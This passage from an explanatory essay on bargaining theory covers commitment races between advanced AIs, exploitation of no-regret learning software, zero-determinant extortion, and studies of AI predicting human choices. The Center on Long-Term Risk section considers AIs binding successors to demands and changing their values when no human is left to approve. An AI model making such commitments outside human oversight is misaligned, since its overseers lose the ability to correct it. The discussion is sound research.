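which is true when r is above about one in a thousand. The essay's author admits that the argument may fail at one of its assumptions, that a simulated player would care about the real player's money. If the assumption holds, it applies to bargaining too. A responder looking at an offer of $1 might be inside the proposer's forecast, where a refusal would make the real offer higher.

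Now suppose the player reasons much better than the predictor. She can simulate him, so she knows what is in the closed box before she chooses. Whatever she finds, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, so she takes both. The predictor cannot simulate her, but he can work out that a player who already knows the contents will take both boxes. He therefore leaves the closed box empty, and she gets $1,000. A player who couldn't simulate the predictor, and whom he correctly expected to take only the closed box, would have got $1 million.

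Readers of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, call the problem Agent Simulates Predictor. It goes back to a 2011 post by Slepnev. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* examines agents that act on what they can prove about their choices. The strong agent can prove that taking only the closed box would pay nothing, but it cannot prove that it would pay $1 million. The author grants that taking both boxes might be right for an agent that can't be sure the predictor's reasoning is consistent, but still finds this asymmetry worrying.

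Soares and Fallenstein described a bargaining version of the problem in 2015, which *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. A human and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The machine can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't understand how the machine works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, so she writes 9. The machine foresees this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that better prediction could harm an agent.

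In the discussion that followed, one reader said that a rock resting on the accelerator can beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Another replied that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose, not because it is stupid. Someone else noted that the human in the example also correctly predicts that the machine will write 1. Her advantage comes from knowing this one fact and making a choice that doesn't depend on anything else the machine might do.

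This is somewhat encouraging for people who face a stronger reasoner. A person doesn't need to match the machine's intelligence, but she does need to be right that it will accommodate her, and it could have committed to writing 9 as well.

Suppose she thinks there is a chance r that the machine will accommodate her, and that otherwise it will write 9 whatever she does. Writing 9 earns her $9r on average, and writing 1 earns her $1 for certain, so writing 9 is better if r is above 1/9. In the $100 game, refusing anything below $99 is better than accepting any offer if r is above about 1%. Someone who cares only about her average winnings should therefore hold out unless she is almost sure that the predictor has bound himself. This puts the predictor at a disadvantage, because he can read her commitment but has to convince her of his. If he binds himself and she doesn't believe it, both get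 nothing. An exact predictor would foresee this and not bind himself.

The person loses her advantage if she becomes convinced. She can then take $1 or refuse on principle, so a predictor who expects her to take it has a strong reason to convince her.

### Rocks and the people who make them

One reply is that a bargainer should not reward commitments made to exploit her. If an offer of $1 is unfair, it is just as unfair from a machine that can't offer anything else.

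This reply must also account for real rocks. A driver should go around a boulder in the road, since refusing to give way has no effect on the boulder. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that stubborn agents too simple to negotiate with are either like actual rocks or were built by someone more intelligent who had already chosen a commitment. In the second case, the real negotiation is with the builder. A commenter extended the argument to bargainers who make themselves unable to negotiate. Refusing their offers punishes their earlier decision to do so, even though they can no longer decide anything.

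It may be hard to tell a natural rock from a disguised tool. The commenter suggested that such disguises would be self-defeating, because if most rocks in the game turned out to be disguised former bargainers, players would begin to suspect and refuse all rocks.

Suppose a responder who thinks $50 is fair keeps meeting machines that can only offer $20. A share f of the machines are facts of nature that would be there whatever she did. The rest belong to owners who predict her policy and would offer $50 if building a $20 machine didn't pay. If she always accepts $20, she gets $20 from everyone. If she always refuses it, she gets nothing from the natural machines and $50 from the owners, or

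50(1 − f)

on average. Refusing is better if f is below 0.6. Above that, she is mostly punishing boulders.

### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI risk, has proposed a less costly rule. The responder decides what division is fair, and accepts an unfair offer just often enough that the proposer never profits from making it. Suppose she thinks $50 is fair and he offers $20. If she accepts, he keeps $80, so she accepts with probability slightly below

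50/80

or 62.5%. At 60%, he earns $48 on average, less than the $50 he would have kept by making a fair offer. She earns $12, where a policy of always refusing would earn her nothing.

In general, she accepts an offer of x dollars, where x is less than 50, with a probability just under 50/(100 − x).

| Offer | Her chance of accepting stays just below | Her average take, at most |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 83.3% | $33.33 |
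| $30 | 71.4% | $21.43 |
| $20 | 62.5% | $12.50 |
| $10 | 55.6% | $5.56 |
| $1 | 50.5% | $0.51 |

He gets just under $50 on average in every row. In practice she would lower her chance of accepting a little more for each step down in his offer, so that he does worse the less he offers. This rule is much milder than retaliation because it destroys only enough of the surplus to remove his profit from a low offer. That matters if he made the low offer by mistake or has a different idea of what is fair.

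The rule takes no account of when or why he committed himself to $20. He can bind himself first, show her the contract and throw away the key, and she still accepts with the same probability. If he foresees that, he has no reason to bind himself. It also does better than outright refusal in the example with natural machines, because she now earns up to $12.50 from each of them. Her average is

12.5f + 50(1 − f)

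which is more than $20 as long as f is below 0.8.

A predictor can use the same rule against a responder whose threshold is $99. He offers her $99 with a probability just under 50/99 and otherwise makes an offer she refuses. She averages a little less than $50, so she would have done better with a threshold of $50. The rule costs him only about 50 cents on average, since he would otherwise have got $1. If both sides follow the rule and agree that an equal split is fair, they divide the money equally, and neither the extraction result nor the commitment result holds.

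The rule works only if the predictor can't foresee the random draw, as he couldn't with the robot's random number generator in the earlier example. Suppose the responder draws one random number to decide which offers she will accept, and the exact predictor foresees it. He then offers the least she will accept in that game. This is $1 in about half of the games and about $16 on average, using the probabilities in the table extended to every whole-dollar offer. She would do better with a plain threshold of $50.

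Walking away some of the time, as a bargaining policy, requires that the other side care about its average take and that you know roughly what the deal is worth to them. When two people divide $100, each person knows that the other keeps whatever they don't get. But a shopper who doesn't know the seller's costs can't work out how often to walk away.

The rule doesn't settle what counts as fair, which is a harder problem. If he sincerely thinks $30 is a fair offer and she thinks $50 is, she accepts only about 71% of the time, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. This is still better than having two systems that fight whenever their definitions of bullying differ. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes an earlier version of Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The players' sets can differ.

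A proposer could use the same method against her idea of fairness. He could resolve to reject believers in an equal split just often enough that they would do better to believe $30 is fair. His policy is no less consistent than hers, and each is trying to shape what the other regards as a best response. To choose between them, one has to argue that $50 is a better answer than $30, or that most bargainers will find it more natural. Such an argument is plausible for two strangers dividing $100, but much less so when one side did more of the work or has more to lose.

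### Could superintelligent bargainers work it out?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that nobody has to commit in a hurry. On this argument, an agent can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided it doesn't simulate the other side until it has finished. Both sides will then commit without having simulated each other, and since both know this, both will ask for about half.

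A penalty scheme can keep a small overlap in demands from destroying the whole pie. Suppose each side demands 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, because a share of x has to satisfy x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x). If each had demanded 60%, they would end up with 20% each. In both cases, each side's share falls below 50% by three times the amount its demand exceeded 50%.

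The extra half point matters because if each side only cut the other down to 49%, a demand of 70% would carry no risk. It would get 70% from a timid opponent who asked for 30%, and 49% from everyone else.

Within days, on 13 April 2025, the author gave the solution only a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately while thinking about what to demand. On 16 April the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rock that had become a rock without knowing about the exception. Each agent seems to gain from this, since it avoids a fight and can't encourage anyone who doesn't know about it. But if many agents reason this way, becoming a rock pays after all, at least for those who do it without thinking it through. The author still thought the penalties might keep a small overlap from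 turning into a disaster.

The broader disagreement is about agents that choose a policy before they learn the facts and then keep to it. Researchers call these agents updateless and usually illustrate the idea with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, he pays her $1,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses her $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays. The responder who holds out for $99 and refuses $98 reasons in much the same way.

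Soto argued in February 2024 that updateless agents can still get into commitment races, even though they already act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act. A policy that responds to what the other side does avoids crashes, but the other side can exploit it. An agent can prevent this by ignoring what the other side does, at the risk of a crash. The better policy depends on what the agent believed when it chose, which may have been very little. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless and was later glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

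Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent can safely learn whatever it can, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Knowing more can hurt it only if someone accepts a loss to punish it for knowing. Soto agreed that such an agent can keep learning, but replied that it is hard to decide in advance which information its actions should depend on, since no rule gives the right answer whatever the agent believes. Two updateless agents that start from different beliefs can choose policies that clash.

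Soto also questioned the assumption that more intelligence would solve the problem. A Go player that becomes more intelligent will find it easier to beat a human, but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves at the same rate. He thought bargaining was more like playing against a copy. More intelligent agents would find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share for themselves. Cooperation might improve faster, but he said he had seen no convincing argument that it would.

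Another participant suggested a compromise in which agents would take account of everything they work out by reasoning but keep their original policy when they observe something new. Nobody would then have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The participant accepted that such agents would lose out in some situations. Soto doubted that every other agent would give up exploiting those who reason further, and he noted that philosophers have had difficulty separating what is learned by reasoning from what is learned by observation.

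### Making a lost race less costly

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, set out its plans for work on limiting the damage from incompatible commitments. In its central example, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each needs time to check what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's.

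An AI might try to avoid this by promising to drop its demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. But an opponent who learns of the promise can exploit it by demanding more, so each side has a reason not to make it. The group also treats deciding to become updateless as a commitment, which an agent can make too early like any other.

Its preferred remedy is what Oesterheld and Conitzer call a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The two AIs could, for example, keep their demands but agree that if the demands clash, they will settle the matter less destructively than they otherwise would. They don't have to agree on what is fair, which is the difficulty with the other proposals. In another version, an agent protects itself from threats by adopting a "surrogate goal", something harmless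 that it cares about only for bargaining purposes. It gives in to threats against that goal as readily as to threats against what it really values, so if a threatener targets the surrogate goal and carries out the threat, less is lost.

However, making conflict less harmful can encourage people to risk it, much as insurance can make people careless. Suppose that in the $100 game both sides get $20 instead of nothing when both hold out. A bargainer who expects the other to hold out now earns $20 by doing the same and $1 by yielding. Holding out is better whatever the other side does, so both hold out every time and earn $20 each. This is more than the $1.98 they averaged in the randomising equilibrium, but if they had been splitting the money equally, each has lost $30. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this problem and expects agents to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't encourage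 the other side to raise its demands. It has not yet settled how to define that condition.

The group thinks that advanced AIs will probably adopt these schemes without being told to, but it worries that the AIs or the people overseeing them may first make a commitment that rules the schemes out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left nobody to give that approval. The group plans to test current models for reasoning that would rule out such options. So far it has only anecdotal evidence, which suggests that the models mostly reason poorly about the subject even when given a good deal of background.

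## Does the answer change when the two sides meet again and again?

Bets, refusing machines and surrogate goals are all ways to prepare for a single encounter. Somebody who bargains often has a simpler tool, because she can refuse a low offer today and let tomorrow's proposers hear about it. Suppose most proposers offer her $40, but one tries $20. If she takes it, she is $20 better off today. But if a share w of later proposers hear that she took it and also offer her $20, she loses $20w on average in each later game. With n games still to come, refusing pays better when

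wn > 1

If one proposer in ten would hear that the responder refused, she needs more than ten further games to gain from refusing. With that many games, the refusal that looked irrational in the textbook game earns her money without her having to bind herself to anything.

### Fair offers in an evolving population

Such refusals can spread even if nobody works this out, as Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) showed with an evolutionary model in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*. In the model, successful strategies become more common, either because people imitate them or because those who use them have more offspring.

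In a simplified version with $100, a greedy player offers $20 and accepts $20. A fair player offers $40 and refuses $20. A soft player offers $40 but would accept $20. Everyone plays both roles equally often. If proposers know nothing about responders, fair and soft players earn the same when there are no greedy players, because nobody offers $20. Soft players can therefore become common by chance. Once they make up more than three quarters of the population, a greedy newcomer earns more than anyone else, and greedy players take over.

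Now suppose others sometimes learn that a responder is soft, so soft responders receive $35 on average instead of $40. Soft players then earn $5 less than fair players against either kind of opponent, and they die out before greedy players can profit from them. Any reduction, however small, has this effect. Greedy players can still take over if there are enough of them at the start. In a population with no soft players, that means more than 65%.

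Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players, each with an offer and a threshold, the lowest offer they would accept, that could take any value. Each played about 50 games in each role per generation and left offspring in proportion to their winnings. The offspring copied their parent's offer and threshold with small random changes. A proposer made his usual offer unless he knew that the responder had accepted less, in which case he offered the lowest amount he knew she had accepted. One time in ten, he tried a slightly lower offer. When players heard nothing about the offers others had accepted, offers and thresholds both fell close to zero. As more players heard about each deal, both rose towards half, and the threshold settled slightly below the offer.

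The even split depends partly on excluding from the simulation any players who demanded more as responders than they would keep for themselves as proposers. Nowak and colleagues explain in a note that without this restriction, if proposers know thresholds perfectly, the responder in effect makes the offer. Evolution then leads to proposers giving up almost everything, a complication they call "perhaps unrealistic". This is the same outcome as in the commitment result, although the players here do no reasoning.

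A much cruder record can also encourage cooperation between people who will never meet again. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) models players who change partners and carry a single mark, either clear or stigmatised. Some are honest types who cooperate with a clear partner and defect against a stigmatised one, so a young player who cares about the future has a reason to keep her record clear. That incentive weakens as players give less weight to later payoffs, and a young player who judges each action by how it would turn out with the worst possible partner always exploits the partner she has.

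### A reputation for being immovable

Economists have studied how well one patient player can do against a series of opponents who each play once. According to Manea's lecture slides, *Reputation*, she can end up with a wide range of payoffs if everyone is certain that she is rational. But Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found that if opponents think there is some chance, however small, that she always plays the strategy a leader would choose, her average payoff approaches the leader's payoff as she becomes more patient.

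The earlier game, in which two people can each hold out for $80 but get nothing if both do, shows why. Suppose one woman plays it against a series of newcomers, each of whom knows what happened in all her previous games. As before, a newcomer does better to yield if he thinks the chance that she will hold out is above 60%. At first, the newcomers all think there is a 1% chance that she is a mechanical type who always holds out. She is actually an ordinary person who cares about money, but she decides to hold out every time.

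A newcomer who clashes with her must have thought the probability that she would hold out was 60% or less. By Bayes' rule, when she does hold out, the next newcomer's estimate of the chance that she is mechanical rises by a factor of at least 1/0.6. Nine such clashes raise it from 1% to more than 99%, so there can't be a tenth. In every other game the newcomer yields and she gets $80, so she averages at least $79.28 over 1,000 games.

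Over 20 games, the guarantee is only $44 a game, which is less than an equal split would have given her, so she has to be patient. But newcomers don't need to start with much suspicion that she is the mechanical type. If they initially put the chance at one in ten thousand, the maximum number of clashes rises from nine to 18. *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning* states the general result that a patient player can secure what she would get by always behaving like the mechanical type of her choice.

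In this example, both sides choose at the same moment, so newcomers can see what she did in every game. Levine and Fudenberg point out that the result needs modifying for other games, because different strategies can look the same to an observer. In the ultimatum game, for example, if proposers have always offered a responder $50, newcomers can't tell from her record whether she would have refused $30. If she has refused $40, her threshold could be $41 or $60, and the next proposer may try $41. If it is $60, she may have to refuse many offers before proposers believe it.

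The other side can also be patient and pretend to be stubborn. Economists often study this case with Abreu and Gul's model, where each side holds out while the other grows more convinced that it will never give way. *Conditional Recall* (2025) applies the model to a bazaar where a vendor asks $10,000 for a carpet. The customer would pay up to $12,000 but is convinced that the vendor values it at only $2,000. If neither gives way, an ordinary customer eventually concludes that the vendor really is stubborn and pays. But a customer who can make himself forget how many rounds have passed never reaches this conclusion, so the vendor gains nothing by holding out.

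A reputation with one opponent can also affect bargaining with another. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) extends the Abreu–Gul model to a central party who bargains with two others. Suppose the chance of being truly stubborn is 2% for the central party, 1% for the weaker of the other two and 6% for the stronger. Against the weaker party alone, the central party has the better reputation and the advantage. With both at the table, the central party may give way at the start, and both of the others gain. This happens when the ratio of the stronger party's probability to the central party's (three here) is greater than the ratio of the central party's to the weaker party's (two here). The result still holds when all three probabilities shrink towards zero in the same proportions.

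### Holding an opponent to a quarter of the gains

The patient player makes newcomers give way by convincing them that she won't back down. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that a player can do something similar against a single opponent who has no beliefs about her.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so in a single game both defect, though both would have been better off cooperating. When they play many times, each can respond to what the other did in earlier games.

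Press and Dyson's extortioner bases each move only on the previous round. If both players cooperated, she cooperates again with probability 11/13. If she cooperated and her opponent defected, she cooperates with probability 1/2. If she defected and he cooperated, the probability is 7/26, and if both defected, she defects. With these probabilities, her average gain above 1 point is three times his, however he plays. Either player can be sure of at least 1 point by always defecting, so the surplus here is the gain above 1.

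| How the opponent plays | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

In the last row, he always cooperates, and she settles into cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11 and defecting in the other 4. He gets 3 points when she cooperates and 0 when she defects, an average of 1.91. She gets 3 points when she cooperates and 5 when she defects, an average of 3.73. He does best by cooperating all the time, even though she is exploiting him.

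She can demand a larger multiple than three, but as it grows, his best average falls towards 1 and he has less reason to cooperate. Her average can never exceed 4.33. Like the proposer in the ultimatum game, she can push him down towards his reservation value but not below it.

The extortioner needs to predict only that her opponent will move towards whatever raises his own score. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who changed his play in small steps, each of which did so. They tried ten versions of how he adjusted, all with a multiple of five. In every one, she ended up with 3.94, the highest score the strategy allows, and he got 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens, but they did prove that a longer memory wouldn't help him. If she remembers only the last round, then for any plan he bases on the previous thousand rounds, some plan based on only the last round gives both players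 the same scores.

An opponent who understands her strategy can refuse to cooperate in the hope that she will lower her demand. Press and Dyson say this makes the game an ultimatum game. Refusing hurts her more than him, since she loses three points for each one he loses. But they add that his resistance is useless if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch". He is then in the same position as someone facing the machine that offers $20, and whether he should resist depends on whether she chose the strategy because she expected people like him to give in.

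Extortion works less well among many players than in a single pairing, partly because extortioners can meet each other. When two do, each enforces a gain three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. They get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that extortionate strategies are not stable in an evolving population and turn into less coercive ones. Extortioners could avoid the problem by recognising each other, but the paper predicts that this advantage would be short-lived because their opponents would evolve to counteract it. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) adds that an extortioner can control the scores only in her own matches, and other players may be doing better in matches without her.

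*From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) found that evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies, which accept the smaller share when the players don't fully cooperate. In an experiment published in 2014, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had people play against computer programs that were either extortionate or generous. The extortionate programs outscored the people they played but earned less than the generous programs, because people held back cooperation at a cost to themselves. Most participants therefore behaved like responders who refuse low offers, unlike Press and Dyson's adapting opponent.

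Extortion does better when the two sides come from separate populations, because extortioners then never face each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) gives the example of a host species and the organisms that live inside it. Companies and their customers are also separate populations. The findings against extortion may therefore apply less to a company that deals with thousands of customers than to a group of equals.

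No one has found a strategy that wins in every setting. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments, and none did well across the different settings.

### When learning is the weakness

Many buyers now leave their decisions to software that learns from experience, especially in online advertising auctions. Computer scientists judge such software by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by making the best single choice every time. A no-regret rule is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever the other side does. Even so, a seller can exploit a buyer who uses one of several standard no-regret rules.

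*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a seller offers one item to the same buyer in each of 600 rounds. The item is worth $25 to her half the time, $50 a quarter of the time and $100 a quarter of the time, so its average value is $50. No fixed price earns the seller more than $25 a round, or $15,000 in all. For each of the three values, the buyer's software keeps a running total of what she has gained so far by buying at that value. It buys as long as the total for the item's current value is positive.

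The seller gives the item away for the first 300 rounds, then charges $100.

- When the item is worth $100, she always buys, since she never pays more than it is worth.
- When it is worth $50, she gains $50 a time in the first half and loses $50 a time in the second. Her total reaches zero only at the end, so she keeps buying throughout.
- When it is worth $25, she loses $75 a time in the second half, which uses up her earlier gains by round 400. Then she stops.

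The seller earns $10,000 in rounds 301 to 400, when she buys every time, and another $10,000 in the last 200 rounds, when she buys half the time. The total of $20,000 is a third more than he could earn with any fixed price. By adding more options and timing them carefully, he can take almost all of the $30,000 that the items are worth to her.

The seller takes nearly everything here without predicting what the buyer wants. Her value changes at random from round to round, so he has nothing to learn about it, and his scheme is the same whatever the values are. He needs to know only how her software learns. She could do better by comparing her behaviour at one value with her behaviour at another. If she had stopped buying at round 400 when the item was worth $50, as she did when it was worth $25, she would have finished $2,500 ahead on those rounds instead of breaking even. Braverman and colleagues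 prove that if her software makes such comparisons, the seller can do essentially no better than charging the best fixed price every round.

A buyer who never bids more than the item is worth to her is safer, but not completely safe. The same seller can sell only at $50 for the first 200 rounds and then also accept $25. In the rounds when the item is worth $100, she keeps paying $50 to the end, because bidding $50 builds up an early lead in gains that bidding $25 only just makes up by the last round. The seller earns $17,500.

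Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who pays $100 for something worth $50 isn't necessarily foolish, because when the price jumps she can't know whether the change is permanent or an anomaly. They also cite a study of auctions on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which found that most bidders behaved much as no-regret rules would predict.

### Which learners are safe?

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied the same problem in games of all kinds. Under mild assumptions about the game, a player facing any no-regret learner can earn close to a leader's payoff. He only has to repeat the strategy a leader would announce until the learner finds the best response. The learner becomes the follower because it adapts to his fixed strategy.

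Against some learners, an opponent can do even better than a leader, who announces a strategy and sticks to it. Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the learner chooses between Left, Middle and Right, and its opponent between Up and Down. When the opponent plays Up, the learner gets 0.01 from Left, −1 from Middle and 0 from Right. When he plays Down, the learner gets −1, 1 and 0. He wants the learner to choose Right while he plays Down, which earns him 2. As a leader, he could average at most 0.

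Instead he plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. A learner that always picks the option with the best total so far chooses Left in the first half. After five rounds of Down, Left's small lead is gone and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now give the learner 1 a round, but its total from the first half is almost −500, and it doesn't recover until the end. The opponent gets 2 a round for 495 rounds, an average of almost 1 a round over the whole game.

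A more careful learner avoids this trap. For each option it has been choosing, it checks whether another would have done better in the same rounds. Once it starts choosing Right, it sees that Middle would have done better in every one of those rounds, and it switches. Learning rules that pass this test over time have no swap regret. Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent of such a learner can earn more than a leader would in the long run. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner that fails the test, there is some game in which an opponent can earn substantially more than a leader would.

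The protection stops the opponent from doing better than a leader, but a leader can already do very well, and the learner is still the follower. It can also be slow to take effect. If a mistake costs the learner only a cent and earns the opponent a dollar, the learner may keep making it for a long time before its regret is noticeable. Hartline reports a 2025 result that games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions than this test, and most bargaining has both.

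A learner with no swap regret can be harder to exploit but may also let an opponent find the leader's best strategy sooner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which an opponent who doesn't know that strategy can find it fairly quickly by playing against such a learner. Against a learner that relies on running totals, finding it can take exponentially longer as the number of options grows. An opponent who faces several learners at once may do worse than a leader would. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners.

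### When a record helps the person it describes

The software in these examples learns from the past but doesn't account for how its choices will affect the seller's later prices, though people sometimes do. Suppose the earlier seller's six buyers who would pay $100 and four who would pay $50 all come twice. Without records, he charges $100 both times and earns $1,200. With records, he could charge $100 on the first visit, then $100 to those who bought and $50 to those who didn't. If the buyers don't expect this, he earns $600 on the first visit and $800 on the second, or $1,400 in all.

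But a buyer with a value of $100 who does expect this will not buy on the first visit, because then she can buy for $50 on the second. To persuade her to buy both times, the seller has to let her keep the $50 she would gain by waiting. He then gets at most $150 from each of the six buyers like her and $50 from each of the other four, or $1,100 in all. He would earn more by ignoring the record, if he could convince buyers that he would ignore it. Acquisti and Varian reached this conclusion in 2005 for a seller who can commit to a pricing policy, and found that tracking is generally profitable when buyers are short-sighted. In a 2020 model by Bonatti and Cisternas, a buyer meets a series of sellers who each see a score based on her past purchases. If she understands this, she buys less to keep her score down, and average prices fall.

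Like a responder who turns down $20, this buyer gives up a deal now so that her record will show somebody harder to please. A buyer who doesn't know that sellers use her purchase history does nothing to shape it, so it shows them what she will pay. Disclosure rules like the FTC's draft policy could therefore affect prices even if no seller stopped tracking, because more buyers would know that holding back might get them a better price later. Buyers who can't wait lose out. Somebody who needs medicine today, or who expects to use a shop only once, gains little from a better record.

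A record of refusals also gives a bargainer no leverage unless refusing hurts the other side. If a driver declines a $20 job, the delivery company can offer it to the next driver. If half the drivers nearby would take $20, the company needs two offers on average to find one. It may learn from her refusals to stop offering her $20 jobs, but it has no reason to offer her $30 while others will work for less. She would get $30 only when few other drivers were available, or when enough of them refused as well.

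## How do people and today's AI systems fare when they bargain?

The delivery company has a record of how the driver answered the kind of offer it is about to make. Predictors often have less direct evidence, such as a person's answers to a survey or her choices in another game. Researchers have tested how well AI systems predict people's choices from such evidence and, in separate experiments, how well the systems bargain.

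### How well can AI forecast one person's choices?

Centaur is a Meta language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained further on 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing, and Centaur predicted those people's choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. Its error scores imply that it typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, against 57% for the specialised models. In a test with four economic games, it guessed other players' moves correctly 64% of the time when they were people and 35% when they were artificial agents.

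Centaur's input usually included the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Choices from other tasks are less useful for prediction. In the experiment by Asano and colleagues, including them raised the probability the model gave to people's actual choices in the social games only from roughly 32% to 34%. On the ultimatum game, the model reached about 21%, half a percentage point more than a small version of Centaur that the researchers built for comparison.

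A more elaborate approach is to build a simulated copy of a particular person, often called a digital twin. A language model is given everything the person has said in an interview or survey and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Park and colleagues did this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), using two-hour interviews that an AI system conducted with 1,052 Americans. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), the copies matched people's answers on a standard survey of social attitudes 83% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. On economic games, the figure was 66%. People don't always repeat their own choices, which limits how accurate any predictor can be.

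Another set of AI copies of people uses more than 500 survey answers per person. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), these copies were 71.7% accurate, or about 87.7% as consistent with people's answers as the people themselves were. They reproduced about half of the behavioural effects researchers looked for.

These accuracy figures are less impressive than they seem. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the people behind those copies to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, then asked the copies the same questions. They scored accuracy by how close the answers were, so a copy that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629 on average. The language model scored 0.734 when it knew nothing about the person, 0.746 when it knew 14 facts such as age,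 income and political party, and 0.748 when it had all their earlier answers. The last two scores are statistically indistinguishable.

The full record helped the model tell people apart. Across the studies, the correlation between a person's answer and her copy's averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 when the copy was based on the 14 facts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the copies' answers varied less than people's did, so a proposer who relied on them would make nearly everyone a similar offer. Peng and colleagues also found that the copies behaved too rationally. In an ultimatum game, such a copy might accept low offers that the real person would refuse.

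Kinzinger and Hartmann got a much higher correlation, 0.59, with copies of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. Their best copies were 78.8% accurate. They tested the copies on questions held back from the same survey, and a person's other answers are probably more useful for predicting those than for predicting responses in an unfamiliar experiment.

Copies that predicted thresholds with a correlation of only 0.20 would help a proposer little. They would shrink the spread of thresholds he had to allow for by about 2%, compared with about 19% at a correlation of 0.59. The proposer who knew only that a threshold lay between $35 and $45 gave up $5 on average by offering $45. If that loss shrinks in proportion to the spread, the weaker forecast would save him about 10 cents and the stronger one about a dollar.

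Forecasts are better for people the predictor already knows. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), AI copies of companies' finance chiefs predicted the real executives' survey answers best when the model had their answers to earlier surveys, and only weakly for executives answering for the first time. A company that deals with the same customers every week has similar evidence about them, which a stranger lacks even with a powerful model.

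### Finding the gains from a trade

A bargainer can do better than another by predicting what the other side will do, by calculating better, or by refusing to give in. An experiment that only compares two kinds of bargainer usually can't show which of these made the difference.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models and a purpose-built statistical program in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value, between 10 cents and $1, for each of the other colours. Players take turns proposing a swap, which either of the others can accept, and the game ends after nine proposals. The human players received a bonus based on their gains.

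The statistical program, a Bayesian agent, works much like a proposer who learns thresholds from refusals. At first it treats every value the other players might have as equally likely. Each time somebody accepts or refuses a swap, it rules out the values that don't fit that response, then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80% of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 54 to 69%, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents achieved 42 to 45%.

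People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips. Other people accepted these offers more often than Bayesian agents accepted each other's offers, which usually asked for more chips than they gave. But an equal swap can fail where an unequal one would benefit both players. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both players, while a blue chip is worth 60 cents to one and 90 cents to the other. The first player would lose 10 cents on each blue chip she swapped for a green one, so she refuses. If she gave four blue chips for six green ones, each player would gain 60 cents. People often passed up better trades, although many said afterwards that they had wanted to be fair or to cooperate.

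GPT-4o's generous offers earned it about as much as people earned. It often offered more chips than it asked for, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. Because it gave its chips away early, it couldn't take better offers later.

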